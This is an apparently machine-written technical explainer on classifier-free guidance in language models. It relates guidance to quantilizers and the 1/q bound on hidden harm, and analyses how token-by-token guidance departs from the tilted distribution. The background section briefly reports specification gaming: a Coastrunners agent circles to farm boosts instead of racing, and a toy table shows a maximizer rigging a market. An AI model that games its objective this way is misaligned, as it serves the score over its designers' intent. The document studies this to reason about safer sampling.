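# Classifier-free guidance in language models and the human distribution of text

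## Background: sampling text from a model, and quantilizers

Classifier-free guidance makes a generative model follow its prompt more closely. It runs the model once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. The technique emerged in text-to-image generation, and *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models.

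The quantilizer comes from the theory of safe AI agents. A system that maximizes a goal may find solutions that nobody wanted, so a quantilizer instead picks at random from the better actions that a trusted source, such as a person, might take. Language models imitate human writing, so they are an obvious choice for the trusted source, and a prompt can ask for the better examples of that writing. Guidance might seem only to strengthen the prompt's effect.

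### Tokens, texts and their probabilities

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the earlier tokens. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 make a text with probability 0.01. Every long text is therefore extremely improbable. Even if each token has probability 0.5, a text of 200 tokens has a probability of about one in 10^60. It is more useful to compare the probabilities of two texts, or of the same text under two ways of sampling.

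The model outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each token. To get probabilities, the program exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Temperature is a number that the program divides the logits by before exponentiating them. At a temperature of 0.5, the same three tokens get probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Squaring the original probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one gives the same result. A low temperature favors tokens that were already likely, whether or not the prompt made them likely.

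Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of the logarithm of one over each outcome's probability, measured in bits if the logarithm has base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The distribution over the three tokens above has an entropy of 1.20 bits at a temperature of 1 and 0.64 bits at a temperature of 0.5.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new distribution has moved from an old one. The density ratio of an outcome is how many times more likely it is under the new distribution than under the old, and KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over draws from the new distribution. In the example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 moves the distribution by 0.17 bits. The theory of quantilizers depends on the largest density ratio, which can be large even when the KL divergence is small.

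### What a prompt selects

A language model learns its probabilities from text that people wrote. Without a prompt, it samples a text x from the unconditional distribution, p(x), so common kinds of text appear often. Given a prompt c, it samples from the conditional distribution, p(x|c), which favors texts that tend to go with such a prompt. If the model imitated people perfectly, p(x|c) would be the human distribution, which is the distribution of texts that people would write in the situation the prompt describes. Real models only approximate the human distribution, and developers usually train them further to be helpful assistants, which moves them away from it.

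Naming an expert author in the prompt selects a subset of the text a model could sample from. Suppose specialists wrote 500 of 10,000 answers to a medical question, and that specialists are right 90% of the time and everyone else half the time. An answer drawn at random is right 52% of the time. Suppose also that a cardiologist's byline appears on 250 of the specialists' answers and on 95 of the others, since some people claim expertise they lack. A model that had learned these proportions exactly would, given that byline as a prompt, draw from those 345 answers. Specialists wrote 72% of them, and about 79% are right.

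The prompt has improved the answers without instructing the model to be correct. It has also introduced the other features of text with that byline, such as jargon, the specialists' own errors and, occasionally, the writing of people who falsely claim to be specialists.

How far can a prompt push up the probability of any one text? Bayes' rule gives the answer:

p(x|c) / p(x) = P(c|x) / P(c)

Here P(c|x) is the probability that text x came with prompt c, and P(c) is the share of all texts that come with c. P(c|x) cannot exceed one, so the density ratio cannot exceed 1/P(c). In the medical example, P(c) is 0.0345, so no answer becomes more than 29 times as likely. If each specialist's answer has an even chance of carrying the byline, each becomes about 14.5 times as likely. The other answers become, on average, 0.29 times as likely. Selecting by prompt makes weaker texts less common but does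 not remove them all.

### Quantilizers

Designers seldom write down everything they care about. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a system trained to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners, whose score was a reasonable measure of racing until a learner maximized it. The system got its highest score by circling in one spot to hit the same boost repeatedly, and it never completed the race.

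Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to maximizing and published the main paper on it in 2016. A quantilizer needs a base distribution over actions, a goal that ranks the actions, and a fraction q. It keeps the highest-ranked actions that together hold a fraction q of the base distribution's probability, then samples from them in proportion to their base probabilities. MIRI suggests in its announcement of the work, *New paper*, that the base might be a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them.

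The abstract of Taylor's paper describes an agent that has the task of making money on the stock market and is indifferent to whether it causes a crash. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate this case and lists the actions in order of profit.

| Action | Base distribution | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold cash | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Buy an index fund | 30% | 0 | 0 |
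| Buy a few shares | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Trade on careful research | 9.9% | 99% | 0 |
| Rig the market and crash it | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |

The quantilizer makes a crash ten times as likely as it was when people chose. The maximizer makes it a thousand times as likely, because it always picks the same action, however rarely people chose it. When q is 1, a quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks toward zero, it approaches a maximizer, but it still never takes an action that has zero probability under the base distribution.

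A program can approximate a quantilizer by drawing, say, a thousand actions from the base distribution, scoring them all and picking at random among the best ten. This takes a lot of computation when q is very small. The LessWrong forum's reference page *Quantilization* describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something to build.

### The 1/q bound

The attraction of a quantilizer is a guarantee about harms that nobody thought to write into the goal. Write B(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding all but a fraction q leaves probabilities that sum to q, so the quantilizer scales the survivors up by 1/q. An action on the boundary, only part of which fits into the top fraction, gets less than that. Hence, for every action and for any cost that is never negative:

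Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under B

The second line follows from the first if you multiply both sides by the cost of each action and add up.

If q = 0.01 and people would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes it at most once in ten thousand. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the expected loss per decision rises from $10,000 to at most $1 million. The quantilizer reaches these limits only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1% for the goal. If disasters are equally common at every rank, the risk stays at one in a million. The limits hold even if the designer doesn't know which case applies or what the disaster is.

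Taylor proved that no other rule can give the same protection with less sacrifice of the goal. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, explains why in terms of an adversary who chooses the hidden cost. If a rule makes one action 500 times as likely as the base does, the adversary can put all of the cost on that action, and the expected cost rises 500-fold. A guarantee against every possible cost therefore needs a cap on the density ratio of every action. Under that cap, a system best achieves its goal by using the whole allowance on the top-ranked actions, which is what a quantilizer does.

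A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection. Suppose a system behaves almost exactly like the base distribution, except that it takes one action 1% of the time, while the base takes it once in a million times. The system's KL divergence from the base is only about 0.12 bits, less than the divergence caused by the temperature change in the three-token example. But the action, and any harm it does, is now 10,000 times as likely.

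The bound also applies to only one choice at a time. A quantilizer with q = 0.125 can multiply expected harm by up to 8 in a single choice, and by up to 64 over two separate choices whose harm depends on the combination. MIRI lists poor behavior in repeated games among the design's known problems. For text, it therefore matters whether the "action" is a token or the whole document, because a modest distortion of each token can compound over hundreds of tokens.

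### A prompted model as a quantilizer

The bound on conditioning, 1/P(c), has the same form as the bound on quantilizing, 1/q. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) concludes that sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model is a natural way to build a quantilizer. The prompt replaces the ranking, and the share of texts that come with such a prompt, P(c), corresponds to q.

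That share can be tiny. In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, Carey accepts that models like GPT-3 can count as quantilizers but calls any guarantee very weak, because q is then the likelihood that a human would write that particular prompt. For example, a prompt of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.1 each has P(c) = 10^−20, so the guarantee is only that no text becomes more than 10^20 times as likely, which is useless.

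But this takes all human writing as the base. We can instead use the human distribution for the situation at hand, which in the medical example is what people write under a cardiologist's byline. Relative to that base, a perfect model with ordinary sampling has a density ratio of exactly one for every text. It is an imitator, or a quantilizer with q = 1, and is as safe as the people it imitates. This base is more useful for judging guidance, because any departure from ordinary sampling shows up as a ratio above or below one.

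### What the guarantee assumes

The 1/q bound is relative to the base distribution, so relying on it requires a trustworthy base. MIRI's announcement acknowledges that the method depends strongly on how the base distribution is specified. Carey points out that in practice a quantilizer has only samples of what people did, not the distribution behind them, and a model learned from those samples can add its own errors. If the model gives a dangerous action a hundred times the probability that people give it, the 1/q bound applies to the inflated probability.

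The second assumption is that the expected hidden cost under the base has a known and tolerable limit, which Carey calls k. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is then at most k/q. Carey thinks the assumption is fair because a teacher may forget to mention a possible failure, but is unlikely to forget one that keeps happening in the teacher's own demonstrations. The assumption suits tasks that people already do without much damage. If people cause a catastrophe once in a hundred attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause one on every attempt.

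"Cost" also has a strict meaning here, which is that the hidden part of the outcome can only subtract value, or at least that its benefits have an upper limit. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have hidden benefits worth 100 and the other half do hidden harm worth 100, so the base distribution is harmless on average. A quantilizer whose top fraction contains only the harmful half loses 100 on every draw. Carey proves that when hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only plain imitation keeps any guarantee. How often real tasks meet these conditions is disputed.

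Ordinary sampling weights a prompt exactly as the model's own probabilities do, so a good enough model writes what people would write. Guidance multiplies the prompt's influence by a number that the user picks. When this gives the prompt more weight than conditioning does, what happens to the text, and to any safety that came from its human source?

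## How guidance changes the choice of each token

### From images to text

Guidance began with image generators called diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until a picture remains. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), Dhariwal and Nichol trained a separate classifier to recognize what a noisy image showed. At each step, their program shifted the image to raise the classifier's probability for the label they wanted, such as "Pembroke Welsh corgi". A number called the scale set the size of the shift.

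In theory a scale of 1 is right, because combining an unconditional model with a perfect classifier gives the conditional distribution. In practice, images made at a scale of 1 did not look like the intended class, even though the classifier gave that class a probability of around 50%. At a scale of 10 the probability rose to nearly 100%, and images meant to show corgis looked much more like corgis. Between the two scales, precision (a measure of realism) rose from 0.56 to 0.76, while recall (a measure of how much of the variety in real images the generator covered) fell from 0.65 to 0.44. Large scales therefore came into use as a practical fix, not as a result of probability theory.

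Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier, which had to be trained separately on noisy images. Following its gradients also resembled an adversarial attack, in which someone alters an image to fool a classifier, so guidance might have improved scores on classifier-based measures of image quality without improving the images. Ho and Salimans instead trained a single network to predict both with and without a label, by randomly replacing the label with a blank during training. To generate an image, they took 1 + w times the prediction with the label and subtracted w times the prediction without it, where w is the guidance scale γ minus one.

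Sanchez and colleagues presented the version for language models at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. According to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026), developers have not widely adopted it for running large language models.

### Deriving the formula

Classifier guidance aims at a distribution that combines the unconditional probability of x with the classifier's verdict, raised to a power:

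p̂(x|c) ∝ p(x) · P(c|x)^γ

Here ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to sum to one. When γ is 0, the classifier has no influence, and when γ is 1, Bayes' rule turns the right-hand side into the ordinary conditional distribution, p(x|c). Larger values count the same evidence more than once. Suppose two medical answers are equally common overall, but the first has a 50% chance of carrying a cardiologist's byline and the second a 10% chance. Ordinary conditioning on the byline (γ = 1) makes the first answer 5 times as likely as the second. Raising γ to 2 makes it 25 times as likely, and raising γ to 3 makes it 125 times.

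Bayes' rule also makes the separate classifier unnecessary. It gives P(c|x) as P(c) × p(x|c) / p(x), and the generator itself supplies both p(x|c) and p(x). This is the implicit classifier. P(c) is the same for every x, so rescaling cancels it and leaves:

p̂(x|c) ∝ p(x|c)^γ / p(x)^(γ−1)

Ho and Salimans caution that inverting a generator in this way may not produce a good classifier. The method loses its guarantees when the generator models the data inaccurately, as every real generator does to some degree.

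Sanchez and colleagues apply the rule to one token at a time. Let w be a candidate for the next token, and let both predictions take into account the text generated so far. The guided log-probability of w is then, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one:

log p(w) + γ (log p(w|c) − log p(w))

Without logarithms, the same rule is:

p̂(w|c) ∝ p(w|c) × (p(w|c) / p(w))^(γ−1)

Guidance takes the probability that ordinary sampling would give a token and multiplies it by a power of the ratio between the token's probability with the prompt and its probability without it. The exponent is γ − 1, so if the prompt made a token three times as likely, guidance multiplies its probability by a further 3 at γ = 2 and by 9 at γ = 3, before rescaling. If the prompt made a token less likely, this factor is below 1.

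Choosing each token this way does not necessarily produce whole texts that follow the distribution the derivation starts from. *Progress by Pieces* (2025) reports that later analyses of diffusion models found it generally incorrect to interpret guidance as sampling from the corresponding distribution.

### Two passes for every token

To generate each token, a program does the following:

1. It runs the model on the prompt followed by the text so far, which gives log p(w|c) for every token in the vocabulary.
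2. It runs the model on the text so far without the prompt, which gives log p(w).
3. It subtracts the second set of numbers from the first, multiplies the differences by γ and adds them to the second set.
4. It exponentiates the results and rescales them to sum to one.
5. It draws a token and appends it to both contexts.

The program can use raw logits in place of log-probabilities, because within each run the two differ only by a constant, which the rescaling removes. The second pass roughly doubles the computation. The last step matters because the two runs must continue the same text. Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *PromptCD* that two texts continued separately would soon diverge, which would make the subtraction meaningless.

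Ho and Salimans had to teach their network to work without a label. Language models can already work without a prompt, because their training text comes in pieces of limited length and they learn to continue whatever piece they get. Leaving out the prompt therefore gives the unconditional prediction. In their benchmark tests, Sanchez and colleagues kept the prompt's last token so that the unconditional run still had something to continue. However, *No Training, No Problem* (2024) describes a way to get an unconditional prediction from an ordinary conditional image model also, by giving it a random label.

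"Unconditional" is a slightly misleading word for the second run after the first token, because that run has all the generated text in its context. Sanchez and colleagues prompted a model with "The dragon flew over Paris, France" and ranked the vocabulary at each step by the difference between the log-probabilities with and without the prompt. The model first wrote about landing on Notre Dame Cathedral. At the start of the next sentence, forms of "dragon" gained the most and years such as 1914 and 1944 lost the most. The generated text had not mentioned a dragon, so only the prompted run had the word in its context. If the first sentence had named the dragon, the two predictions would probably have been closer and guidance would have changed less.

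In the same rankings, the tokens with the largest gains after "flew" included the fragments "ukong" and "skelet", which hardly anyone would write there. They did no harm in this case, since the model went on to write "over", but they show that the difference between two log-probabilities does not measure whether a token is a good choice.

### Negative prompts

The second run can use a different prompt instead of an empty one. If c̄ is this negative prompt, the guided log-probability becomes:

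log p(w|c̄) + γ (log p(w|c) − log p(w|c̄))

Users of image generators list things they want to avoid, such as "bad anatomy", in the negative prompt. The negative prompt cancels out of the formula at γ = 1 and steers the output away from them only when γ exceeds 1.

Sanchez and colleagues tried this with a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's messages. Their negative prompt was the default instruction to write an appropriate response. The positive prompt was nearly identical but asked for, say, a sad response. The shared wording affects both predictions and largely cancels in the subtraction, so γ mainly multiplies the effect of the request for sadness.

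The choice of negative prompt determines which part of the prompt guidance strengthens. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested two choices for chatbots that must follow a developer's rules. One version omitted the whole system prompt from the negative prompt, so guidance strengthened everything the developer asked for. The other omitted only the detailed rules, so guidance strengthened those rules but not the general description of the chatbot's job.

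Guidance raises the ratio between the two predictions to a power, and a negative prompt also removes a limit on that ratio. With an empty prompt, Bayes' rule limits the ratio to 1/P(c) for any text, because the unconditional distribution includes the texts that come with the prompt c. A negative prompt can exclude those texts. If the prompt asks for a reply in French and the negative prompt asks for one in English, a French sentence may be billions of times as likely under the first as under the second, however common requests for French are.

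### An example with four tokens

The table describes a hypothetical model with only four tokens to choose from. The second and third columns give its predictions with and without the prompt, and the fourth gives their ratio. The remaining columns show the effect of guidance at two scales and, for comparison, the effect of lowering the temperature to 1/3 instead.

| Token | With prompt | Without prompt | Ratio | γ = 1.5 | γ = 3 | Temperature 1/3 |
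|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 40% | 0.3% | 79% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2 | 37% | 1.2% | 17% |
| C | 0.19 | 0.2499 | 0.76 | 14% | 0.1% | 4% |
| D | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 | 9% | 98% | 0.0006% |

Token D is rare with the prompt and far rarer without it. Ordinary sampling with the prompt picks it once in a hundred times. In base-10 logarithms, D's log-probability is −2 with the prompt and −4 without it, a difference of 2. At γ = 3, guidance multiplies this difference by 3 and adds the result to −4, which gives 2. D's weight before rescaling is 10^2, or 100. The same calculation gives B a weight of 1.2, A about 0.35 and C about 0.11. After rescaling, D has a probability of 98%.

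A user of guidance would hope to favor B, because the prompt doubles its probability and it was a reasonable choice to begin with. B overtakes A at a scale of about 1.58, but D overtakes B at about 1.87, and any higher scale increases D's lead. As γ grows without limit, the token with the largest ratio gets all the probability, no matter how rarely the prompted model would have chosen it.

Lowering the temperature never changes which token is most likely. A temperature of 1/3 cubes the conditional probabilities before rescaling them, so D's probability falls almost to zero. Guidance at γ = 3 also cubes the conditional probabilities, but it then divides each one by the square of the token's unconditional probability. D has a conditional probability of 0.01 and an unconditional probability of 0.0001, so its weight is 0.01³ / 0.0001² = 100. The two methods give the same result only if the unconditional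 distribution gives every token the same probability, because then the division affects all tokens equally.

Guidance and a lower temperature can even have opposite effects on entropy. A lower temperature always concentrates an uneven distribution. In the example, guidance at γ = 1.5 spreads it out, raising the entropy from 1.54 bits to 1.77, because it takes probability from the most likely token and gives some to D. At γ = 3 the entropy falls to 0.14 bits, but the distribution has concentrated on the least likely of the original four tokens. The effect is usually smaller in real models at moderate scales. Sanchez and colleagues found that guidance lowered entropy on average and kept most of the same top tokens but changed their order, which a change of temperature cannot do.

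Ho and Salimans presented guidance as a way to get something like low-temperature samples from diffusion models, where more direct methods had produced blurry images. Language models already have a temperature setting that works. Guidance gives them a different kind of control, which depends on small probabilities that a low temperature would have suppressed.

Guidance also makes the outcome sensitive to errors in the unconditional probabilities. Suppose the model's unconditional probability for D were 0.001 instead of 0.0001, and C's were lower by the same amount. Ordinary sampling with the prompt would not change, because it doesn't use the unconditional probabilities. At γ = 3, however, this change of less than a tenth of a percentage point would reduce D's share from 98% to 38%.

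### The plausibility constraint

Tokens like D occur in real models. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) subtracted the log-probabilities of a small language model from those of a large one. In a passage where the correct next token was "1961", the token with the largest difference was "NetMessage". The large model gave it a probability of 3 × 10^−9 and the small model 8 × 10^−14, a ratio of about 37,500.

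Whether such a token appears depends on the guidance scale, γ. Ordinary sampling would choose "NetMessage" once in 300 million attempts. If the two models roughly agreed about every other token, sampling with guidance would choose it less than once in a million attempts at γ = 1.5, but about 80% of the time at γ = 3.

Li and colleagues prevent this by discarding implausible tokens before comparing the rest. Their rule keeps a token only if the large model gives it at least a fraction α of the probability of its top token. They set α to 0.1. For guidance, the same rule uses the prompted model's ordinary probabilities:

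keep w only if p(w|c) ≥ α × the highest p(w|c) of any token

In the four-token example, the top token is A, with a probability of 0.50, so the threshold is 0.05, which excludes D at 0.01. At γ = 3, the remaining tokens have probabilities of 72% for B, 21% for A and 7% for C. This is much closer to what someone who asked for more emphasis on the prompt would expect.

The threshold rises with the model's confidence. If the top token has a probability of 0.02, as it might at the start of a story, the threshold is 0.002 and dozens of tokens can pass. If the top token has a probability of 0.99, no other token can pass, so the subtraction has no effect. Li and colleagues also needed the threshold for this second case. Their tokenizer splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn", and after "unic" both models gave "orn" a probability close to 0.99. The difference between their log-probabilities was therefore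 almost zero, lower than for some bad continuations, so a method that used only the difference would have misspelled the word.

Mu and colleagues added the constraint to guidance on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, also with a threshold of 0.1, but found only modest gains. The constraint does not limit how much guidance can change the probabilities of the tokens that pass. If D had a conditional probability of 0.06 and an unconditional one of 0.0006, and A were reduced to 0.45, D would clear the new threshold of 0.045 and get more than 99% of the probability at γ = 3. The constraint also distorts the distribution itself, because it always excludes the original D, which the prompted model would have chosen 1% of the time.

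### The same subtraction with other pairs

Researchers have applied the arithmetic of guidance to other pairs of predictions, and the choice of pair determines what the subtraction amplifies.

| Method | First prediction | Second prediction | What it amplifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | Model with the prompt | Same model without it | The influence of the prompt |
| Guidance with a negative prompt | Model with the wanted prompt | Same model with the unwanted prompt | The difference between the prompts |
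| Context-aware decoding | Model with a document and a question | Same model with the question alone | The document, relative to what the model learned in training |
| Contrastive decoding | Large model | Small model | Whatever the large model does better, or merely differently |

Context-aware decoding, introduced by Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) in *Trusting Your Evidence*, is effectively classifier-free guidance. It is designed to make models rely on a supplied document when it conflicts with their training. Without it, LLaMA read a text listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but when asked how many times Argentina had won, it answered "Two", as older text would suggest. Context-aware decoding takes 1 + α times the logits with the document and subtracts α times the logits without it, so γ is 1 + α. Both runs include the question, so only the document's influence grows.

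Shi and colleagues used γ = 1.5 for summaries and γ = 2 for tasks in which the document contradicts what the model learned in training. In one such task, the instruction asks for a quotation that ends in the word "early", and the text to complete is "Better late than". Ordinary decoding produced "never", and context-aware decoding produced "early". The method increases the document's influence whether or not the document is true. Another of their tests replaces the right answer in a passage with a random name and gives the model a point for repeating that name. Following the document is desirable if it is more reliable than the model, but not if someone has tampered with it.

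Contrastive decoding compares two models on the same prompt. Li and colleagues found that large language models sometimes repeat themselves or drift off topic, and that small ones do so more often. They therefore subtract the log-probabilities of a small model, the "amateur", from those of a large one, the "expert". This penalizes the habits that both models share and favors tokens that are much more probable under the expert. In the "1961" passage, the expert gave the correct year a probability of just 0.1 and also favored repetitions such as "Hawaii", but the subtraction favored the year.

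This works only if the amateur makes the same kinds of mistakes as the expert, but more of them. Li and colleagues paired an expert of 13 billion parameters with an amateur of 125 million from the same family. They report that an even cruder amateur, which only counts short sequences of words, makes the text worse because too many of its errors are unrelated to the expert's. The subtraction then penalizes mistakes the expert was unlikely to make anyway.

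Their original method ranks tokens by the difference alone and searches for the text with the highest total, whereas guidance keeps the first model's own probabilities and draws at random. Ranking by the difference alone is the limit of guidance as γ goes to infinity, so only the plausibility constraint keeps the text sensible. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later form by O'Brien and Lewis that takes 1 + β times the expert's logits and subtracts β times the amateur's, which is the guidance formula with γ = 1 + β. Both models must use the same vocabulary because the program subtracts token by token.

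The amateur in contrastive decoding can also be the expert model with part of its context removed. Li and colleagues suggest giving it only the last token of the prompt, which favors text that depends on the earlier tokens. With this amateur, contrastive decoding and guidance use the same pair of predictions. They differ mainly in how strongly they weight those predictions and in whether they choose text by search or by sampling.

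Bi and colleagues combine one model, two opposed prompts and the plausibility constraint. In one pair, the positive prompt tells the model to answer from the supplied context, and the negative prompt tells it to answer from its own knowledge. They subtract k times the log-probability under the negative prompt from the log-probability under the positive prompt, without increasing the weight of the latter. For k below 1, this equals guidance at γ = 1/(1 − k) followed by a temperature of the same value, so k = 0.5 gives guidance at γ = 2 and a temperature of 2. The higher temperature flattens the distribution again but preserves the order of the tokens, so a token that guidance has made the most probable remains so.

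Shao and colleagues trained a small model on hateful text to steer a larger one away from it. They found that ordinary contrastive decoding suppressed too many useful tokens and could produce nonsense. Their version lowers only the scores of the tokens whose probability under the small model is highest relative to their probability under the larger one. A token like D, to which the second model gives almost no probability, gains only its proportional share of the probability that the penalized tokens lose.

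## Which distribution guided text comes from

Applied to whole texts, the formula behind guidance defines the distribution that Sanchez and colleagues want to sample from. It can be written as:

p̂(x|c) ∝ p(x|c) · P(c|x)^(γ−1)

This is the tilted distribution, where x is a complete text. It reweights the texts that ordinary sampling would produce according to how likely the prompt is given each full text. The earlier form, p(x|c)^γ / p(x)^(γ−1), gives the same distribution.

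A program could sample almost exactly from the tilted distribution by drawing a huge number of complete texts from the prompted model, weighting each by (p(x|c) / p(x))^(γ − 1), and picking one with probability proportional to its weight. Guidance avoids this computation by reweighting one token at a time, but the texts it produces follow a different distribution.

### The missing factor

After reweighting the candidates for the next token, the program divides the weights by their sum, so that they become probabilities. Let h be the text so far. The sum is:

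Z(h) = the sum, over all tokens w, of p(w|h,c)^γ / p(w|h)^(γ−1)

The probability that guidance produces a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so it contains one of these sums for every token:

guided probability of x = [p(x|c)^γ / p(x)^(γ−1)] ÷ [Z(h₁) · Z(h₂) · … · Z(hₙ)]

The first bracket is the weight that the tilted distribution gives to x. The product in the second bracket generally differs between texts, because each Z depends on the tokens chosen so far. If it were the same for every text, rescaling would cancel it and the two distributions would match.

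Equation 6 in the paper by Sanchez and colleagues says that a product of normalized token probabilities is proportional to its first bracket, which treats the second bracket as a constant. *Progress by Pieces* takes the same step for models that generate images token by token, despite its warning about diffusion models. In *Cola2*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) are more careful about their own text model. They derive the reweighting for a single prediction, then point out that the normalizing factors depend on what the model has already generated, so a formula for complete texts does not follow automatically.

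He, Rojas and Tao (2025), in *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, write the missing factor Z as exp((γ − 1)D), where the divergence D measures how far the prompted prediction is from the unprompted one. Z is 1 if the two predictions agree. If they differ and γ is above 1, Z exceeds 1 and grows with γ. Compared with the tilted distribution, guidance therefore gives too little probability to texts with many points where the prompt changes the prediction a lot. At γ = 1, Z is always 1 and guidance matches the tilted distribution.

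### A two-token example

Suppose a text has two tokens and the guidance scale is 2. The first token is equally likely to be a or b, whether or not the model sees the prompt. After a, the probability that the second token is x is 0.9 with the prompt and 0.5 without it; otherwise it is y. After b, x and y are equally likely with or without the prompt.

Guidance gives each first token a weight of 0.5² / 0.5 = 0.5, so *a* has a probability of 50%. After *a*, *x* has a weight of 0.9² / 0.5 = 1.62 and *y* has a weight of 0.1² / 0.5 = 0.02. These add up to 1.64, so *x* has a probability of 1.62 / 1.64 = 98.8%. After *b*, the weights add up to 1 and guidance leaves the probabilities unchanged.

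The tilted distribution assigns a weight to each complete text. The text ax has a probability of 0.45 with the prompt and 0.25 without it, so its weight is 0.45² / 0.25 = 0.81. The weight of ay is 0.01, and bx and by each have a weight of 0.25. The weights add up to 1.32, and the two texts that start with a account for 0.82 of that, or 62%.

| Text | Ordinary sampling | Token-by-token guidance | Tilted distribution |
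|---|---|---|---|
| ax | 45% | 49.4% | 61.4% |
| ay | 5% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| bx | 25% | 25% | 18.9% |
| by | 25% | 25% | 18.9% |

The gap widens as the scale increases. Samples from the tilted distribution start with *a* 74% of the time at γ = 3 and 90% of the time at γ = 5, while guided samples do so 50% of the time at both scales. The gap also widens with length. In a text made of twenty such pairs, the tilted distribution at γ = 2 makes it about 20,000 times as likely that every pair starts with *a* as that every pair starts with *b*, while guidance makes the two equally likely.

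Guidance can also favor the wrong opening. Suppose the prompt raises the probability of opening with *a* from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers that of opening with *b* from 0.6 to 0.4. The prompt has no further effect after *a*, but after *b* it raises the probability of *x* from 0.1 to 0.9. At γ = 2, guided text starts with *a* 77% of the time. Under the tilted distribution, text starts with *b* 71% of the time, because the prompt raises the probability of *bx* by a larger factor than that of any text starting with *a*.

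### Why guidance misses the better opening

The implicit classifier, P(c|x), shows what goes wrong. Suppose half of all texts come with the prompt. Then, in the first example, P(c|x) is 0.9 for the text ax, 0.1 for ay, and 0.5 for both texts that start with b. Without the prompt, x and y are equally likely after a, so the classifier averages 0.5 over texts that start with a, the same as for texts that start with b.

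Guidance squares this average and gets 0.25 for both openings. The tilted distribution squares the classifier's value for each complete text and then averages, which gives (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41 for a and 0.25 for b. The share for a is therefore 0.41 / (0.41 + 0.25), or the 62% in the table. Guidance weights an opening by how well its continuations fit the prompt on average, so it gives no extra weight to an opening that leads to one excellent fit and one poor one.

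Guidance takes account of what the model would ordinarily write next, but not of how guidance will also push the later tokens toward the prompt. *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models* (2026) makes the same simplification explicit in a related method, which steers a model toward sequences with a high reward. That method chooses each token on the assumption that the unmodified model will write everything after it.

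To correct the error, a program would have to multiply each candidate's weight by the total weight of all its possible continuations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 continuations of just ten tokens. Guidance samples the tilted distribution without this correction only when the whole output is a single token, because nothing follows it. Many of the benchmark answers that Sanchez and colleagues tested are only one or two tokens long. Over a page of prose or code, the distribution of guided text can differ much more from the tilted distribution.

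### The same problem in diffusion models

Most of the theory of guidance concerns diffusion models. At each noise level, these models estimate the score, the direction in which the probability of the noisy image rises fastest. Guidance combines the scores with and without the prompt in the same way it combines log-probabilities for text.

The resulting direction would be right for a distribution that was first blurred with noise and then tilted. Sampling from the tilted distribution requires tilting first and then adding noise. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) stress in *What does guidance do?* that the order matters. It also matters for text, where the unwritten remainder takes the place of the noise. In the two-token example, tilting the distribution of first tokens leaves the probability of *a* at 50%, but tilting the distribution of complete texts and then looking at their first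 tokens gives 62%.

*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) solves a simple case exactly. The data are single numbers that follow a bell curve with a variance of 2 without the prompt and 1 with it. The paper compares two standard samplers that give identical results without guidance. DDPM adds random noise at every step, and DDIM is deterministic after its random start. The table gives the variance of the output, calculated from the paper's formulas.

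| γ | Tilted distribution | Guidance with DDPM | Guidance with DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

Here both samplers concentrate the output more than the tilted distribution would, but in the two-token example guidance fell short of that target. Guidance is therefore not consistently stronger or weaker than the tilted distribution.

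Bradley and Nakkiran also proved that, in the limit of very small steps, guidance with DDPM is equivalent to alternating between two operations. A predictor removes a little noise, as a DDIM step without guidance would. A corrector then moves the image randomly, with a bias toward places that are more probable under the current noisy distribution tilted at a scale of 2γ − 1. A guidance scale γ of 3 therefore gives the corrector a scale of 5. The corrector takes only one step at each noise level, which is too few to reach its target distribution.

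This explanation relies on a diffusion model's ability to adjust the entire image at every step. A language model never revises a token it has written, so it has nothing that could act as a corrector. *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar objection for models that generate images token by token. These models have no equivalent of the equation that takes a diffusion model from noise to data, so explanations based on that equation don't directly apply.

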